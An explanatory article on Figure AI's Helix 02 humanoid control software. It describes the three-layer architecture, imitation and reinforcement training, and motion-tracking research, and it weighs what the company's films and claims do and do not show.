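# Helix 02: Figure AI's whole-body control model for humanoid robots

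## What Helix 02 is and the problem it addresses

Helix 02 is control software for humanoid robots. The American company Figure AI released it on 27 January 2026. The software uses camera images, readings from touch sensors in the fingertips and measurements of the robot's joints to control the whole body, from the feet to the individual fingers. An earlier version, Helix, appeared in February 2025 and controlled only the upper body. Helix 02 runs on Figure 03, the company's third humanoid robot.

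Figure released the software together with a four-minute film of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher. In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the written announcement that accompanied the film, the company made four main claims:

- The robot did the dishwasher task from start to finish, walking included, with no resets and no human help. Figure believes this to be the longest and most complex task that a humanoid has completed autonomously.
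- One neural network connects every sensor on the robot to every motor.
- A learned controller for balance and movement, trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and in simulation, replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code.
- Touch sensors and cameras in the palms make finer handling possible, such as taking a single pill out of an organiser or pushing 5 ml from a syringe.

The dishwasher and pill demonstrations are on publicly available video. Figure has published no scientific paper on Helix 02, so the company is the only source for the claims about training data and discarded code. Figure described the results as early.

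### Helix 02, Figure 02 and Figure 03

Figure numbers its robots and its software separately, so "02" appears in the names of both. Figure 02 is a robot from August 2024 and Figure 03 is one from October 2025, while Helix 02 is the second major version of the software.

Press reports have confused the names of the software and the robot. Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, wrote of "the robot, Helix 02". Tangermann, in *New Helix Video Shows Robot Loading and Unloading Dishwasher Pretty Damn Well*, correctly described Helix 02 as software but misidentified the robot in the video as Figure 02, probably because Figure 02 had loaded a dishwasher using the first Helix. McQuarrie (2025) reported that earlier demonstration in *The Figure 02 Robot Can Autonomously Fill the Dishwasher*, four months before Helix 02 came out.

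Helix 02 is software that runs on a robot, and Figure's later *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* refers to "Helix-02-equipped humanoids". The robot in the new film appears to be a Figure 03. Figure's caption mentions only "a Figure robot", but Helix 02 uses palm cameras and fingertip sensors that the company introduced with Figure 03, and The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* also identifies the hardware as Figure 03's.

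### The company

Brett Adcock founded Figure in 2022, after co-founding the online recruitment marketplace Vettery and the electric air taxi maker Archer Aviation. In September 2025, Figure announced more than $1 billion in new funding that valued the company at $39 billion, including the new money (Figure, 2025). Investors included Nvidia, Intel Capital and Qualcomm Ventures. According to The News International's *Nvidia eyes major investment in Figure AI robotics* (2026), Nvidia was in talks in October 2026 to invest another $1 billion.

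Figure wants its robots to work in homes as well as in factories and warehouses. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, says Figure plans to start with commercial work and move into households later. Figure 02 worked in a trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Figure 03, however, is designed more for the home. It has washable textiles in place of hard machined parts, foam where fingers could get pinched, and charging coils in its feet so that it can recharge by stepping onto a stand.

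Production has been slower than the factory's stated capacity. Figure announced that its first line could make up to 12,000 robots a year. About thirteen months later, in November 2026, *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (Koetsier, 2026) reported that the company had built its 1,000th Figure 03. By then Figure had also finished designing a successor, Figure 04. A firm that raises money on this scale has an interest in releasing impressive films, so there is good reason to ask what each one leaves out.

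### Joints, motors and sensors

Engineers call the independent ways in which a humanoid's joints can move its degrees of freedom. A human elbow has one because it only bends, while a shoulder has three because it can swing forward, lift sideways and twist. The hands of Figure 02 have 16 degrees of freedom, according to The Robot Report. The first Helix controlled 35 at once across the upper body, and Helix 02 must also control the legs.

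An actuator, usually an electric motor with gears, drives each joint. Engineers measure its strength as torque, or turning force, in newton metres. New Atlas, drawing on Figure's promotional film for Figure 02, lists 50 newton metres at the shoulder and 150 at the hip and knee. Fifty newton metres can hold about ten kilograms half a metre from the joint, ignoring the weight of the arm. The legs need more torque because they carry everything else. Software can command a joint by giving it a position to reach, such as a 90-degree bend at the elbow, or by setting the torque directly.

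The robot's cameras and touch sensors measure the world around it, while its other sensors measure the robot itself. According to Figure, the cameras of Figure 03 have twice the frame rate and a quarter of the delay of the previous generation's. Delay matters because if a cup has moved, a robot acting on an old image will reach for the cup's previous position. The palm cameras cover moments when the hand or a cupboard door blocks the view from the head, and each fingertip sensor registers a force of about three grams, the weight of a paperclip. The robot's measurements of its own joint positions, joint speeds and body motion are called proprioception, a term from physiology for the sense that lets a person touch their nose with closed eyes.

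### How a robot gets its behaviour

A robot's policy is a function that maps what its sensors detect at one moment to what its motors should do next. It is written a = π(o), where o is the observation, a the action and π the policy. The computer evaluates this function many times a second, and the small actions add up to a movement. Programmers can write a policy by hand as a set of rules, but Helix and Helix 02 use neural networks, which contain millions of numbers set during training. Helix is a vision-language-action model (VLA) because it takes images and a spoken or written instruction as input and outputs robot actions.

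Imitation learning, one of the two main ways to train a policy, starts from recordings of someone doing the task correctly. For each recorded moment, the training procedure compares the action π(o) that the network proposes from observation o with the recorded action a, and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. A common choice is to minimise the average of (π(o) − a)² over all recorded moments.

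The recordings often come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while the robot records what it senses and what the person makes it do. *Helix*, Figure's announcement of the first version, reports a training set of about 500 hours of such data. Figure then had a separate AI model watch each clip and write the instruction that would have produced the robot's movements.

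A video of a robot working under its own policy can look exactly like one of a robot teleoperated by a hidden operator, so Figure labels its Helix 02 videos "fully autonomous, not teleoperated".

A well-known weakness of imitation is that small errors build up. An error takes the robot into a position that no demonstration covered, where its next action is likely to be worse, and a two-legged robot can end up falling. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and receives a score, called the reward, for what happens, rather than being given the correct action. Training then makes actions that led to high total reward more likely. A walking policy, for example, might gain reward for every moment it stays upright and lose some for jerky motion.

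Learning this way takes an enormous number of failures, which would wreck real robots, so engineers run it in simulation, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings where falls do no damage and thousands of copies can practise at once. Simulated friction, weights and motor delays never quite match the real ones. A common remedy, domain randomisation, varies these properties from one simulated copy to the next so that the policy cannot depend on any exact value. Figure trained the balance layer of Helix 02 entirely in simulation, where it learned to imitate recorded human movement.

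Neither method by itself gives a robot that can walk into any house and be useful. *RDT2*, a 2026 paper on a general-purpose robot model, notes that most systems work well only in the settings and on the hardware they were trained on. Figure described the same difficulty in terms of the effort needed to teach a robot one new behaviour, which took either hours of programming by a highly trained expert or thousands of demonstrations. A home requires many behaviours, with objects of unpredictable shape and texture.

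### Walking and handling at the same time

Loco-manipulation means walking and handling objects as one continuous behaviour. It is hard because walking and handling disturb each other, so a controller that treats the legs and the arms as separate problems gets both slightly wrong. A standing robot stays upright only while its centre of mass is above the area its feet cover. Figure 03 weighs 61 kg and can carry 20 kg, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. If the robot holds a 5 kg stack of plates half a metre in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre moves forward by almost four centimetres. With the full 20 kg it moves about twelve, and the body has to lean back to compensate. Each step lifts one foot and shrinks the area of support to the size of the other. Stepping also moves the shoulders, which pushes a reaching hand off course, and correcting the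 arm shifts the weight again. Contact adds forces that the controller cannot predict exactly, such as the pull of a stiff dishwasher door.

The usual workaround has been to alternate between separate controllers. One walks the robot to the counter and stops, the robot steadies itself, a second controller reaches and grasps, and then the first takes over again. Figure calls these handoffs slow and brittle, but does not mention that separate controllers let engineers test each one alone and tell which one failed. Helix 02 controls the legs and arms together and divides the work by speed instead. A slow layer interprets the scene and the instruction, a faster one handles movement, and the fastest handles balance.

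Loading a dishwasher is hard even for a robot that stands still. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, on the 2025 task, explains that the robot may have to pull a dish from a cluttered stack, turn it over or pass it from one hand to the other, and that the racks allow errors of only about a centimetre. Helix controlled only the upper body in that task. When the robot also has to carry the dishes across a kitchen, any error in where it plants its feet becomes an error in where its hands end up, while the tolerance at the racks stays the same.

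### What kinds of evidence exist

There are six kinds of evidence about Helix 02, and they differ greatly in value. Figure's written account is the only source for most of the design. It describes what the company says it built in enough detail for an engineer to judge whether the design is plausible, but it cannot establish how well the system works.

Published experiments from other research groups fill part of that gap. These groups have built controllers on similar principles, compared them with alternatives, and reported both failures and successes. Their results can show that a method works and what it contributes. Because the results come from other robots and code, they make Figure's claims more or less believable but don't confirm them.

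A film of a single run shows that a robot can do a task, provided that the film has no hidden cuts and the robot no hidden operator, but it gives almost no evidence of how often the robot succeeds. If a robot succeeds in only one attempt out of ten, a crew that films twenty attempts still has an 88% chance of getting at least one good take to show viewers. Outside assessments of such films come mostly from journalists who watched the same footage as everyone else. They are good at spotting missing information but do not add measurements. The Decoder, for example, pointed out that Figure gave neither an error rate nor the number of attempts behind the dishwasher film.

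Long continuous runs are harder to cherry-pick because the camera also records the failures. They show that a robot can keep working for hours, usually at one repetitive job in one place, but not that it can cope with an unfamiliar kitchen.

Counted trials are the most informative evidence because they report failures as well as successes, which gives a success rate. Figure has published no counted trials of Helix 02 in homes. It did publish its own count for a later version, Helix 2.5, from 420 attempts in thirty homes, but nobody had independently tested any of Figure's home demonstrations as of December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

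## Figure's written account: three layers from camera images to motor commands

Helix 02 has three layers, and the upper two come from the first Helix. Figure published much more technical detail about the first Helix in February 2025 than about Helix 02 eleven months later, so most of what outsiders can work out about the new model is based on the older design.

### The original Helix

In early 2025, engineers who wanted a neural network to control a robot had to choose between breadth and speed. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and normally outputs text, has learned the appearance and names of thousands of household objects from internet data, but it is large and slow. A small network trained on recordings of a robot can react hundreds of times a second, but it performs poorly with objects and instructions that aren't in the recordings. Figure combined one of each and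 ran them at different speeds. It called the small network System 1 and the large model System 2, after psychology's terms for fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation.

Figure built System 2 (S2) on an open-source vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Seven to nine times a second, S2 processes a camera image, the positions of the robot's wrists and fingers, and a plain-language instruction. It outputs a latent vector, a list of numbers that condenses what the lower layer needs from the scene and the instruction. In one demonstration, the instruction was "Pick up the desert item", and the robot picked up a toy cactus. Figure tested only with objects that were not in the training recordings, so the model most likely learned the link between deserts and cacti from its internet training.

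System 1 (S1) has 80 million parameters, about one percent as many as S2. It runs 200 times a second on the same kinds of images and joint readings as S2, plus the latest vector from S2. It outputs targets for the position and angle of each wrist, how far each finger should bend and spread, and where the torso and head should point, covering 35 degrees of freedom in total. It also estimates what percentage of the task the robot has completed, which gives engineers a signal for ending one behaviour and starting another.

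Memory speed largely explains why Figure split the work. For each output, a chip has to read a network's parameters from memory. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, S2 occupies 14 gigabytes, so producing eight outputs a second requires reading 112 gigabytes per second. Producing 200 outputs a second would require 2.8 terabytes per second, which takes a large data-centre chip. S1 needs only 32 gigabytes per second at its full rate. Each robot carried two low-power graphics processors, one for S2 and one for S1. S2 writes a vector into shared memory whenever it finishes, and S1 uses whichever vector is there, so neither program waits for the other.

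Some earlier vision-language-action models produced movements as a string of symbols, the way a language model produces words. That can work for a simple arm whose gripper is either open or closed. But to output 35 values 200 times a second, a model that used one symbol per value would have to produce 7,000 symbols a second. S1 avoids this by outputting all the values at once as ordinary numbers.

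### How Figure trained the first version

The roughly 500 hours of training data came from several robots and operators. Figure said this was less than 5% of the size of earlier datasets for this kind of model. If Figure recorded at S1's rate, the data would still contain 360 million examples, each pairing an observation with the operator's action.

Figure trained S1 and S2 together on these recordings. With o for the observation, ℓ for the instruction, z for the latent vector and a for the operator's action at time t, the set-up looks like this:

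z = S2(o at time t − Δ, ℓ)

â = S1(o at time t, z)

error = (â − a)²

Here â is the action the networks propose, and Δ is a short delay. Squaring the error is an assumption, because Figure says only that it used a "standard regression loss".

Training calculates gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. In Helix, the gradients ran backwards from S1's output, through the vector z, and into S2. Training could therefore adjust a parameter in the language model because doing so helped put a wrist in the right place. Figure didn't have to define what each number in z stood for, since training settled on whatever code reduced the error. The drawback is that engineers can't read the robot's next move from the vector, as they could from a written plan.

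During training, Figure fed S2 an older observation than S1, with the delay Δ between them chosen to match the lag on its robots. If S2 takes the full eighth of a second between its outputs to process an image, and S1 then uses the result for another eighth, S1 follows a goal based on a scene between 125 and 250 milliseconds old. A hand moving at half a metre a second covers 6 to 12 centimetres in that time. Without the delay, both networks would receive the same recorded moment in training, so S1 would learn to treat S2's vector as up to date and would make errors on a real robot.

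Regression can fail when people do the same task in different ways. If half the operators reach around a glass on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is a path down the middle, which hits the glass. Many robot models now use diffusion or related methods instead, which generate one of several plausible movements. Figure has not disclosed whether Helix 02 still uses regression.

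### Adding the legs

The first Helix did not walk. In September 2025, *Project Go-Big* described a version in which a single network produced both walking commands and hand movements. Figure trained the walking part on first-person video that people had recorded while moving around real homes, without any robot recordings. Given the instruction "Walk to the kitchen table", the network produced a forward speed, a sideways speed and a rate of turning.

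Three numbers are enough to steer a robot through a cluttered room, but they do not specify where to put a foot or how far to lean, so another controller had to work that out. Figure did not describe that controller. Steering this way also limits what the legs can do. In the Helix 02 film, Figure's robot pushes a drawer shut with its hip and raises the dishwasher door with its foot, and no combination of walking speed and turning rate describes either movement. A policy must control the leg joints directly to learn them.

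### The layers of Helix 02

Helix 02 gives S1 that control and adds a layer, System 0 (S0), between S1 and the motors. The table lists what Figure disclosed about Helix 02 and uses values from the first Helix where Figure gave no new ones.

| Layer | Inputs | Output | Outputs per second | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | Images of the scene, instruction in words | Latent vector that serves as a goal | Undisclosed (7–9 in the first Helix) | Undisclosed (7 billion in the first Helix) |
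| S1 | S2's vector, head and palm cameras, fingertip sensors, proprioception of the whole body | Target positions for all joints | 200 | Undisclosed (80 million in the first Helix) |
| S0 | S1's targets, joint readings, motion of the robot's base | Motor commands | 1,000 | 10 million |

S2's job has changed least. It still turns images and words into vectors, though the instructions now include "Carry the bowls to the counter", where an earlier example was "Pick up the ketchup". Figure says that S2 does not plan footsteps or decide how arms and legs work together. Like its predecessor, Helix 02 started from a ready-made vision-language model. Figure made this public only in September 2026, when it contrasted Helix 02 with Helix 2.5, which started from random parameters. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, an article from the Chinese company Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技, reports the difference.

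S1 changed more. In the first Helix, it specified where the wrists should be, and a further calculation found shoulder and elbow angles that would put them there. Usually many combinations of angles work, just as you can move your elbow while keeping your hand still on a table. In Helix 02, S1 outputs a target for every joint, from the legs and torso to individual fingers, so it can learn from its training data which posture suits a movement, such as bending the knees to reach a low rack. It also has more to get wrong, and a bad hip target can make the robot fall rather than just drop an object. S1 also receives new inputs from the palm cameras and fingertip sensors.

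S0 is the smallest of the three and the only one whose size Figure has published for Helix 02. Figure lists its inputs as joint readings and base motion, the movement of the robot's trunk as a whole. S0 must also receive S1's targets, because Figure says that it tracks them. It gets no camera images, so S1 has to steer around obstacles such as chairs while S0 keeps the robot upright. When the robot stumbles, following S1's targets exactly could make it fall, so a controller that protects balance has to depart from them at times. Figure does not explain how S0 trades off accuracy against stability.

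Nor is it clear exactly what S0 sends to the motors. Figure writes of "joint-level actuator commands" in one place and of a hierarchy "from pixels to torque" in another. S0 might output torques directly. It might also output joint angles, which the electronics at each joint then convert to torque with a simple rule:

torque = k₁ × (commanded angle − actual angle) − k₂ × joint speed

This makes the joint behave like a damped spring that pulls towards the commanded angle. The constant k₁ sets the spring's stiffness and k₂ sets its damping. Many learned walking controllers work this way because a slightly wrong angle then moves the joint gently off target rather than jerking it.

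### One instruction on its way to the motors

One of Figure's example instructions is "Walk to the dishwasher and open it". The company has not published the signals that pass between the layers, but its description is detailed enough to trace the instruction from layer to layer.

S2 receives the words together with an image of the kitchen. It has to connect the word "dishwasher" to a particular panel in the image and produce a vector from which S1 can generate the right movement. S1 combines this vector with its own, newer images and the robot's current posture, and outputs a target for each joint. At the start of a step, those targets might shift the hips over the left foot and bend the right knee. S0 compares the targets with the actual joint angles and the motion of the trunk, and sends a command to each motor. It repeats this a thousandth of a second later, with new readings and usually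 the same targets.

As the robot walks, the dishwasher fills more of the picture and the vectors from S2 change. The same network sets the targets for the arm and legs, so the arm can start to rise during the last step. Nothing in Figure's description requires a handover from a walking program to a grasping program.

The hand then grips the door, but the hinge is stiffer than expected, and pulling on the door also pulls the robot forwards. This disturbance appears first in the joint readings and trunk motion, and S0 can push back through the ankles and hips within a few milliseconds. S1 receives the fingertip forces and joint readings, which indicate that the door has barely moved, and can respond with targets for a stronger pull or a wider stance. S2 responds last, and if the door will not open at all, it could change the goal only after interpreting a new image of the scene together with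 the instruction.

The first Helix output an estimate of the percentage of the task completed, which it could have used to end this behaviour. Figure has not mentioned that output for Helix 02.

### The timing

If S2 still produces about 8 vectors a second, each one lasts about 125 milliseconds. In that time, S1 produces 25 sets of joint targets and S0 produces 125 sets of motor commands, five for each set of targets. For a robot walking at two steps a second, each step would involve about four new vectors, 100 sets of targets and 500 sets of commands.

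During the four-minute dishwasher task, S2 produces 1,920 vectors, S1 produces 48,000 outputs and S0 produces 240,000. The film shows 61 actions, so an average action lasts just under four seconds and uses about 31 vectors from S2 and nearly 800 sets of targets from S1. If a single bad output from S1 ruined the whole task, the robot could finish nine runs in ten only if fewer than about one output in 450,000 were bad. No policy trained by imitation is likely to be that accurate. Long tasks are possible because most errors are small and later outputs correct them. For example, a hand that drifts two millimetres to the left can move back.

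These totals count outputs, which may differ from the number of new decisions. In May 2026 Figure wrote that two robots tidying a bedroom in under two minutes made "thousands of consecutive correct decisions" at the rate of the policy. At 200 a second, each robot would have made up to 24,000. Figure also wrote that the robots had to update their predictions about each other "tens of times per second". Promotional writing is often loose about numbers, but both statements would fit a common design in which a robot policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries it out before predicting again. If S1 predicted eight sets of targets at a time, it would run 25 times a second and make 3,000 decisions in two minutes, while still sending targets 200 times a second. Figure has not said whether S1 works like this.

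The cameras' frame rate also limits how often S1 receives new visual information. Figure says only that Figure 03's cameras have twice the frame rate of the previous generation. At 60 frames a second, for example, S1's 200 outputs a second would amount to three or four for every new image. The extra outputs could still be useful for grip and posture, because touch and joint readings may refresh faster than the images.

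### Is Helix 02 a single neural network?

Figure calls Helix 02 "a single neural system" and claims that one network connects every sensor to every motor. In the same announcement, it describes three layers, gives S0 its own parameter count and says that S0 tracks S1's output. The Decoder repeated both accounts, describing a single neural network at the top of its article and a "three-tier architecture" further down.

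Mathematically there is no contradiction. S2's output feeds S1 and S1's output feeds S0, so with r for the joint and body-motion readings, the motor command u is

u = S0(S1(S2(o, ℓ), o), r)

A chain of neural networks is itself a larger neural network, but this applies to any robot with learned parts connected in a row, including many that Figure would presumably want to distinguish from its own.

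Joint training is a stricter standard. The first Helix met it, because errors in the robot's actions changed the parameters of both S1 and S2. Helix 02 as a whole does not, because Figure trained S0 entirely in simulation, on human motion, so errors on real-world recordings could not have changed S0's parameters. If S0 always lags slightly on some arm movement, S1 has to learn to compensate. Figure has not said whether S1 and S2 still train together in Helix 02.

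Separating the layers also has advantages that calling the system "single" makes easy to miss. Engineers can test whether S0 keeps the robot upright without running a household task, and they can teach S1 a new chore without risking the robot's balance. In 2025, Figure listed being able to improve S1 and S2 separately as one of the first Helix's strengths.

"Single network" might also mean that one set of parameters performs every task. Figure said this explicitly of the first Helix, which used the same parameters for picking up objects, opening drawers and passing things between robots. Its later statements are less explicit. The Helix 02 announcement says that the same network produces both finger movements and walking, but this concerns one robot doing one task. *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, which Figure published in March 2026, credits the new chores to added data and "the same general-purpose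 architecture". Two networks can have the same architecture, meaning the arrangement of their parts, but completely different parameters, so Figure may have trained one set for the dishwasher and another for the living room.

The next version, Helix 2.5, makes this more likely. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, reports that Helix 2.5 used one common base model but a separately trained version for each of its three chores. For comparison, Tencent's report mentions a Helix 02 policy that performed the same task as Helix 2.5. Neither source establishes how many sets of parameters were used in the Helix 02 films, but they do show that a shared name and base model don't guarantee that one network performs every task.

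The most defensible version of Figure's claim is that Helix 02 has learned networks at every level and no hand-written handoffs between walking and grasping. That would be a substantial change from the usual practice, whether one counts the system as one network or three.

### What Figure has not disclosed

An engineer who wanted to rebuild Helix 02 from the published description would have to guess at the following:

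- **Size and speed.** Figure has not given the number of parameters in the new S1 and S2, named the vision-language model it started from, or said how often S2 runs. The figure of 8 outputs a second is an assumption carried over from 2025.
- **Training method.** The loss for S1 and S2 is unknown, as is whether gradients still pass between them.
- **Number of joints.** Figure says "full body" without a count. TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Figure's chief executive, mentions more than 30 joints. Since the first Helix already controlled 35 degrees of freedom without legs, that number probably leaves out the fingers or is very approximate.
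- **Computing hardware.** In the announcement Figure says that the robot relied entirely on onboard sensors, which leaves open where the computing took place. According to the interview summary it was also on board, as in the first Helix.
- **Instructions during the film.** Figure has not published the text that the robot received.
- **Memory.** Figure says that the robot keeps track of the task for minutes, but not how.
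- **Task-specific data.** Figure has not said how many hours of dishwasher recordings it used or how it made them.

The gaps about instructions and memory are connected. The dishwasher is closed both at the beginning of the film, when it is full of clean dishes, and at the end, when it is running with a new load. A policy that received only the current image and the instruction "do the dishes" could hardly tell these situations apart, yet it should open the door in the first and leave it closed in the second. S2 might therefore also receive earlier images or keep a record of what the robot has done. Alternatively, the robot might receive a series of short instructions, such as Figure's example "Go back to the top rack and pick up the cups", and work through them in order.

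In that case it matters where the series comes from. Figure says that S2 sequences behaviours, which suggests that the network decides the order. But a prewritten list of instructions would produce a very similar video, and so would a separate program that issued each instruction when the previous one was complete. With a prewritten list, the robot's movements would still be autonomous, but a person would have done the long-range planning. Figure's statement that nobody intervened during the run is compatible with all three arrangements.

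The missing information about data is at least as important, and some of it came out on 17 September 2026, when Figure's account of Helix 2.5 compared it with Helix 02. According to 腾讯科技, Helix 02's data came from the places where the robot would operate, and the article gives unloading the dishwasher as an example. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 极客公园, concludes that the robot learned to do dishes in one particular kitchen and that moving it elsewhere often meant collecting data again. Both articles, like the Korean summary, rely on Figure's own write-up, so they don't independently confirm it. But the disclosure is unflattering to Helix 02, and Figure had little reason to invent it, except perhaps to make Helix 2.5 look better.

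Figure had not mentioned this in January. A policy trained in a room can learn where the cupboards are, how high the counter is and how hard the dishwasher door pulls, so viewers can't tell from the film whether the three-layer design would work equally well in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Figure has not said how much task-specific data either Helix 02 or Helix 2.5 used, only that Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate on the same task with half as much. The amount could be ten hours of recordings or a thousand. One operator recording four-minute runs without a break could make 600 in a 40-hour week, enough to cover many small variations in a single kitchen. In February 2026, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, described data as the company's main bottleneck, perhaps partly because of the cost of repeating such work for every chore and every home. TBPN Digest reports that Figure planned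 to spend at least $100 million collecting data that year.

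## Learning balance and movement from recorded human motion

Figure had S0 learn its motor commands by trial and error in simulation, with a reward for staying close to recorded human movement, a method called motion tracking. The first Helix learned by copying an operator's commands. S0 could not do this because a recording of a person walking shows limb positions but not muscle forces, and a robot with different limbs and weight would need different forces anyway.

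Figure says it trained S0 on more than 1,000 hours of human motion, using more than 200,000 simulations running in parallel. It says the model has 10 million parameters and replaced 109,504 lines of C++. Figure has not published the reward function, a list of the recorded movements or any test results. But several research groups have described the same method in full, and some have counted how often it fails.

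### Converting human motion for a robot

Motion capture typically uses cameras and markers on a performer's body to reconstruct the position of each joint many times a second. Retargeting then turns this moving skeleton into joint angles for the robot. A common method chooses, for each frame, the angles q that minimise

Σₖ wₖ |pₖ(q) − xₖ|²

Here xₖ is the recorded position of body part k, scaled to the robot's size, and pₖ(q) is the position of the same part on the robot when its joints are at angles q. Engineers use the weights wₖ to set which parts matter most. The angles must also stay within the robot's joint limits.

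Matching a person's pose in every frame can still produce a movement that is impossible for the robot. Suppose a person with 90 cm legs takes a 70 cm step, and a robot with 80 cm legs copies the joint angles. The robot's step is only 62 cm. If its hips still travel 70 cm, as in the recording, the foot on the ground has to slide 8 cm. If the robot keeps that foot planted, it falls behind the recorded motion.

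*Fast Motion Retargeting Pipeline for Scalable Humanoid Robot Learning* (2026) reports how much such sliding affects a trained controller. Its pipeline uses a physics calculation to correct the foot contacts before training. On the Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid that many laboratories use, the correction lowered the controller's median global position error from 106 to 86 mm. A second error measure, which appears to exclude where the robot stands in the room, stayed at about 30 mm. Helix 02 may be less sensitive to this drift in position because S1 has camera images and can steer the robot back.

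Figure describes its data as "joint-level retargeted", meaning the recordings have already been converted into angles for the robot's joints. It does not say whether it corrected the contacts or how many recordings it discarded. For *SONIC*, a motion tracker from Nvidia, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) kept 611 of about 700 hours of motion capture. They removed clips of movements the robot could not physically perform, such as climbing stairs and sitting. In a simulation without a chair, a robot that copies someone sitting down falls over.

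### Rewarding a simulated robot for copying

The usual form of the reward comes from computer animation. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, trained simulated characters to copy recorded walks, cartwheels and backflips. Thirty times a second, the policy set a target angle for each joint, and a damped-spring rule turned the targets into torques. The largest part of the reward compared the character's pose with the recording:

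pose reward = exp(−2 × Σⱼ eⱼ²)

where eⱼ is the angle, in radians, between joint j and its recorded position. Their humanoid has 12 joints. If each one is off by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, the sum is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 and the reward is exp(−0.24) = 0.79. At 0.2 radians it drops to 0.38 and at 0.4 radians to 0.02, while a perfect pose earns 1. The pose counted for 65% of the total. Similar terms for joint speeds, the positions of the hands and feet, and the centre of mass made up the rest.

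The exponential keeps the reward between 0 and 1. If the reward were minus the error, the robot would lose reward at every moment. Since a fall ends the attempt, the robot could then improve its total by falling straight away. When the reward is always positive, a robot that falls loses the chance to earn more.

A tracker also learns to balance from these terms, although none of them rewards balance directly. Training adds up the rewards but counts later ones slightly less, often by a factor of 0.99 per step. At 50 steps a second and a reward of 0.9 per step, a robot that never falls collects 90. If someone shoves the robot and it keeps copying the recording closely, it might fall a second later and collect about 36. If it instead throws out an arm and takes an extra step, its reward might drop to 0.4 for half a second before recovering, for a total of about 79, so training favours the extra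 step. S0 probably handles the conflict between accuracy and stability in this way, with no explicit rule for when to depart from S1's targets.

The algorithm that Peng and colleagues used also trains a second network, which estimates the total reward to expect from each situation. Training favours actions that turn out better than this estimate. Engineers discard the second network after training, so it can use information that a real robot lacks, such as the exact friction of the floor.

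Peng and colleagues found that learning acrobatics also depended on how each attempt began and ended. A character that always starts a backflip from standing has to learn to jump before it can learn that landing earns reward, and until it can land, jumping only lowers its reward. They therefore started attempts at random points in the recording, including in mid-air. They also stopped an attempt as soon as the torso or head touched the ground, to keep the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the floor.

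Learning to walk took 61 million samples, or about 23 days of experience at 30 samples a second, and the policy earned 98.5% of the maximum reward. The backflip policy earned 73% and the front flip policy 49%. All the characters were simulated, and most of the policies could perform only one movement.

### One controller for many movements

A household robot needs one controller that can follow whatever movement the layer above requests, so the network must take the target motion as an input. Luo and colleagues gave SONIC ten target poses covering the next second, along with its ten most recent sets of joint and body readings. They trained it more often on the movements it failed at. The reward for accurate copying has several terms, and the one with the largest weight covers the head, wrists and ankles. This term falls to 0.78 of its maximum when they are all 5 cm from their targets, and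 to 0.37 at 10 cm.

They then tested how scale affects performance. An attempt counted as a failure if the height of the robot's trunk, hands or feet strayed more than 25 cm from the target. On 7,016 clips of movement types that were absent from training, a network with 1.2 million parameters succeeded 98.0% of the time and one with 42 million succeeded 99.6% of the time, which reduced the failures from about 140 clips to 28. More motion data and more computing power also raised the success rate, and the gains were largest on unfamiliar movements. The largest training run used 128 graphics processors for a week, with 4,096 simulated robots on each, and amounted to about 400 years of practice.

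A usable tracker needs far less than this. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, trained theirs on a single consumer graphics card in about 25 hours, which covered two and a half years of simulated practice. The tracker then followed all 1,024 test motions without a fall. The test was easier than Nvidia's because a run failed only if the torso touched the ground, and because the movements in the test clips, though new to the tracker, could be of types it had trained on.

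| | Amadio and Mingo Hoffman | SONIC | S0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion data | 11,151 clips | 611 hours (317,189 clips) | More than 1,000 hours |
| Parameters | About 0.6 million, judging by the layer sizes | 1.2 to 42 million | 10 million |
| Parallel simulations | 8,192 | Up to 524,288 | More than 200,000 |
| Network outputs per second | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Success in simulation | 1,024 of 1,024 motions | 99.6% of 7,016 unfamiliar motions | Not published |
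| Success on a real robot | Demonstrated, not counted | 123 of 124 motions | Not published |

Figure's numbers seem plausible compared with these. At Nvidia's density, 200,000 simulations would need about 49 graphics processors, which a company of Figure's size can easily afford. The Decoder calls this kind of parallel simulation standard. S0's network is within the range of sizes Nvidia tested, and the success rate differed by only 1.6 percentage points between the smallest and largest of those.

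Hours of motion are harder to compare. Nvidia's collection includes a mirrored copy of each movement, which doubles the hours without adding new performances, and Figure does not say whether its total includes mirrored copies. A robot would also learn much less from a thousand hours of people walking down corridors than from a hundred hours of people cooking, crouching and carrying. Nvidia lists 33 categories of movement, from dance to tool use, while Figure says only that its collection is "large and diverse".

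These experiments did not test two features of S0. It sends commands 20 times as often as the other two networks, which leave the fast corrections to the spring rule at each joint. Quicker reactions should help when a foot slips, but neither group compared speeds. S0 may also receive less information about upcoming movements. SONIC gets a full second of future targets, while Figure mentions only joint targets that S0 tracks. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman found that removing target joint speeds, leaving only target positions, increased every tracking error by 7% to 15%, even though the network still received a short history of past targets. Removing that history too might have increased the errors further, since removing it alone increased errors in the trunk's position and tilt by 38% to 50%.

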